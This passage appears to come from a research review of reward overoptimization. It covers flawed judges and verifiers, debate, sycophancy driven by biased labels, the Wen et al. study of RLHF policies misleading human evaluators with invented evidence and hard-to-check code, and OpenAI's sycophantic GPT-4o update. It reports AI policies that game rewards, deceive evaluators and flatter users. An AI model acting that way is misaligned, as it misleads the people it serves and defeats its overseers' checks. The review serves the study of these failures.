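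*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges trained as reward models with off-the-shelf ones, using 4-billion-parameter models for both the judges and the policy. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the trained one produced a policy whose gold rating peaked at 802.8 (higher is better), compared with 542.3 for the untrained one. Between steps 320 and 460, however, the trained judge's own rating of its policy kept rising while the gold rating fell to 501.5. The untrained judge's policy was then at its peak, which put it ahead. A better judge can therefore produce a higher peak but a worse policy if training continues too long.

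Researchers could fill this gap by repeating the 2022 scaling experiments with labels from judges of different ability and grading all the policies with the same gold model. This would show how much of the judges' improvement carries over to a reward model trained on their labels.

### Whether the peak disappears or moves

Better oversight might remove the peak in true reward, or it might move the peak beyond the amount of optimization the experiments applied. A run that ends without a decline in true reward is consistent with both possibilities.

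The analysis in Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, helps to distinguish them. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

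Suppose p, the share of answers the verifier accepts, rises from 80% to 85%. If q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 20% to 22%, accuracy increases from 64% to 66.3%. If q rises to 25%, accuracy falls to 63.75% even though the reward has gone up. Once the verifier accepts almost everything, p can hardly rise, so any further growth in q lowers accuracy. With an imperfect verifier, accuracy can therefore fall for as long as the policy keeps learning, though it need not.

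The evidence suggests that stronger judges shift the peak rather than remove it if they stay fixed during training. GPT-OSS-120B kept crediting criteria that the panel rejected, and Wang's strongest judge accepted many more wrong answers at the end of training than at the start. Both judges reduced the damage within the training period, but they kept making the errors that cause it.

Debate is a harder case because the overseer improves along with the policy. If the solver finds a new way to mislead the judge, the critic earns more reward by exposing it. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. The team also tested solvers against critics from slightly different points in training. After about 40% of the steps, neither side consistently beat earlier versions of the other. This suggests the two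 had reached a balance, which would allow accuracy to stay level indefinitely.

The lower learning rate makes this less certain. If the distance a policy moves were proportional to the learning rate, a full debate run would move the policy only about as far as the first quarter of a baseline run. The real relationship is probably less simple, and the baseline was already exploiting the judge heavily by about that point, so slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a decline could still begin later. When the judge was weakened, its reliability still deteriorated under debate, even with a rebuttal. Settling the question would require plotting accuracy against KL divergence and continuing debate training well past the KL divergence at which the baseline's accuracy fell.

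Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training run alone whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and policy parameters looks the same in both cases. Detecting the errors requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

Some warning signs may still work in practice, though they are not guaranteed to. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the policy was to give certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. This measure closely followed the panel's scores, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's in all four main runs. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, including the two in which the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

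## Human evaluators and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used a model or a program as the standard of truth, so few show how human labels differ from what people want. Measuring that difference requires human judges and a task whose correct answers do not depend on those judges. Other evidence comes from developers' accounts of systems that were trained on a flawed reward and released to the public.

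### Labels that favour agreement

One well-documented systematic error in human labels is a preference for agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma and colleagues found in existing human preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Training on such labels can make a policy sycophantic, meaning it endorses what the user seems to believe even when the belief is false.

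*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a condition under which optimization increases this error. With a KL penalty, the best policy agrees with a user's false belief more often than the starting policy does if the starting policy's answers that agree have a higher average value of e^(score/penalty) than its answers that correct the user.

Suppose, as an invented example, that biased labellers prefer answers that agree with a false belief 60% of the time, which gives those answers a 0.41-point lead in reward. The starting policy agrees with the belief 20% of the time, and the scores do not differ in any other way. The best policy then agrees 27% of the time under a KL penalty of 1, 65% under a penalty of 0.2, and 94% under a penalty of 0.1. If the starting policy had agreed only once in a thousand answers, the best policy would agree about 5% of the time under the 0.1 penalty, so the bias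 is much less harmful when the starting policy rarely agrees with the false belief.

Mild optimization could make agreement rarer even if stronger optimization makes it more common. As the penalty shrinks, e^(score/penalty) gives more weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can come to dominate. In that case, a developer who tested for sycophancy after light training would miss the problem. The paper proposes subtracting an agreement penalty from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This works only for a bias that developers already know about.

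Labellers may have other biases that nobody has measured. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that sustained strain at work may change what they reward, regardless of what an answer says about the user's beliefs.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a policy better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two tasks with checkable answers. In question answering, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of people working without time limits had determined the correct answers. In programming, the policy wrote Python solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test.

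The team used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, with rewards that imitated human judgement. For question answering, they tried two reward models. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments.

The researchers had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. Because evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation for the full set of tests was only 0.49. The rule therefore imitated flawed human judgement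 fairly closely, which makes the programming task a good test of the gap between labels and what people want.

For the final evaluation, the team screened out careless candidates, then hired 35 people through a freelancing site for question answering and 10 computing and electronics students for programming. The team sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage provided, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

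| Measure | Question answering, general reward | Question answering, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 76% | 71% | 90% |

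Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. The third row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it failed.

The approval figures are less certain than the error rates. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 4.5 points, so a six-point rise is weak evidence by itself. The increases in accepted errors are much larger and appear in all three settings.

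Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, but the outputs had become harder to judge. They used the full three minutes on answers in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the policy sometimes defended one option and then the other when arguing for a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. It still passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier version failed the first one.

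### Training on the true reward

Wen and colleagues also trained the policies on the true reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. They evaluated the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted increased much less than under the imitated human rewards.

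In question answering, training on the true reward did not push the policy to improve its arguments, so the arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

The comparison suggests that errors in the reward caused most of the misleading behaviour, since training with PPO on a correct reward produced less of it. It also shows a danger in measuring progress by human approval, because a developer who ranked these policies that way could have preferred the one that had learned less.

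The study by Wen and colleagues is weaker evidence about better oversight labels. The true reward scored every answer correctly during training, with no reward model in between, so it is an upper limit on what better labels could achieve. A developer who only partly improved the labels and then trained a reward model on them might get much less of the benefit. The study did not test labels of intermediate quality or evaluators of different ability.

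The experiment also does not show whether correctness peaked during training, because the team compared policies before and after training and did not plot correctness against KL divergence. Under the imitated human rewards, correctness could have risen and fallen back, or it could have stayed flat. A rise and fall would be overoptimization as Gao and colleagues measured it, and stopping earlier would have helped. If correctness stayed flat, there was no gain for early stopping to preserve.

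### The dispute over the question-answering result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the study and traced much of the question-answering result to how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly a standard RLHF pipeline does so.

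They found two problems in the code. The training software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o, which they used as a check, judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models also saw only the question, the two options and the policy's response, not the passage. The policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high score. Each of their rerun policies gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

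Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld the passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened passages alone do not explain the original decline.

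In a sense, the corrected experiment gave the policy a better overseer, since a reward model with the passage can check an argument against the text. But the policy also received the passage, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 23-point gain came from the better overseer.

Wen and colleagues' own comparison partly answers this criticism. If they used the same shortened passages when they trained on the true reward, the policy must have been able to learn something about correctness despite the missing text. They also told Chandna and colleagues that they deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human evaluators often cannot check long sources either. That is a reasonable way to model a weak overseer, but it does not explain why the policy should also lose most of the passage, and the paper mentioned neither restriction.

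The programming result has so far held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input limit, and a cap of 384 tokens on its output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the policy. They also did not repeat the human evaluation for either task, and no published study seems to have done so with a corrected pipeline. The measurements of human error therefore still apply to the policies that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is unclear how often ordinary RLHF would produce similar policies.

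*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a larger human study from Google DeepMind, tested a model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model could manipulate participants when prompted to, and it changed their beliefs and behaviour. Because the prompts asked for manipulation, the study shows that people are vulnerable to it, but not that training a model on their approval produces it.

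### A new feedback signal in ChatGPT

In April 2025, a change to the feedback used in training contributed to a visible failure in GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the updated model on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

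OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once, covering things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory, which lets the system use information about a user, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

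OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasised feedback, saying the company had focused too much on users' short-term reactions.

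A small change in the weights of two reward signals can reverse whether optimization makes a policy more or less flattering. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 3 points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall, so optimization makes the policy less flattering. With weights of 70% and 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so optimization makes the policy more flattering.

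The thumbs data were good labels by some standards. They came from the system's users and concerned answers that deployed models had given, so their coverage was probably better than that of judgements collected before training. But their errors were systematic, because a user who enjoys being agreed with clicks thumbs-up each time the model agrees. Collecting more clicks does not correct this, just as more labels do not help in the toy model of labellers who overrate confident answers.

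The same fault affected the checks before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured its success partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The results were favourable, as were most of its other evaluations, but none of these tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals and released it. Wen and colleagues' study illustrates how this can happen, since its evaluators' approval also rose without a matching improvement in correctness.

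The episode is good evidence that systematic label error matters outside the laboratory, because the failure was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. It is poor evidence about whether or when quality peaked during training, because OpenAI could not observe a gold reward and published neither a curve of quality during training nor a comparison of versions with and without the new signal. The model may have improved before becoming too flattering, in which case stopping earlier would have been enough. If the new weights favoured flattery from the first step, stopping earlier would only have limited the damage. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the share of the failure due to the feedback signal is also unknown.

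Later models seem to have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o and that, according to the company, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. This figure reflects every difference between the two models, so it does not isolate the effect of better feedback.

### A verbal habit that spread between models

OpenAI traced a second, much less harmful habit in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

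OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not say whether this signal came from human labels, an AI judge or a mixture, so the case is evidence of systematic error in a reward, but not specifically of error by human labellers.

The habit also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers with the Nerdy instructions, but creature words became more frequent without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the policy's answers then went into the training data for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit and meant that correcting the reward alone would not remove it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered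 creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it used the words even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

None of the usual warning signs, such as a falling evaluation score, had pointed to the problem. A simple method found the cause without a gold reward, by comparing the scores of answers with and without a given feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* recommends much the same comparison for agreement. But someone has to suspect the feature first. OpenAI measured goblins because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics.
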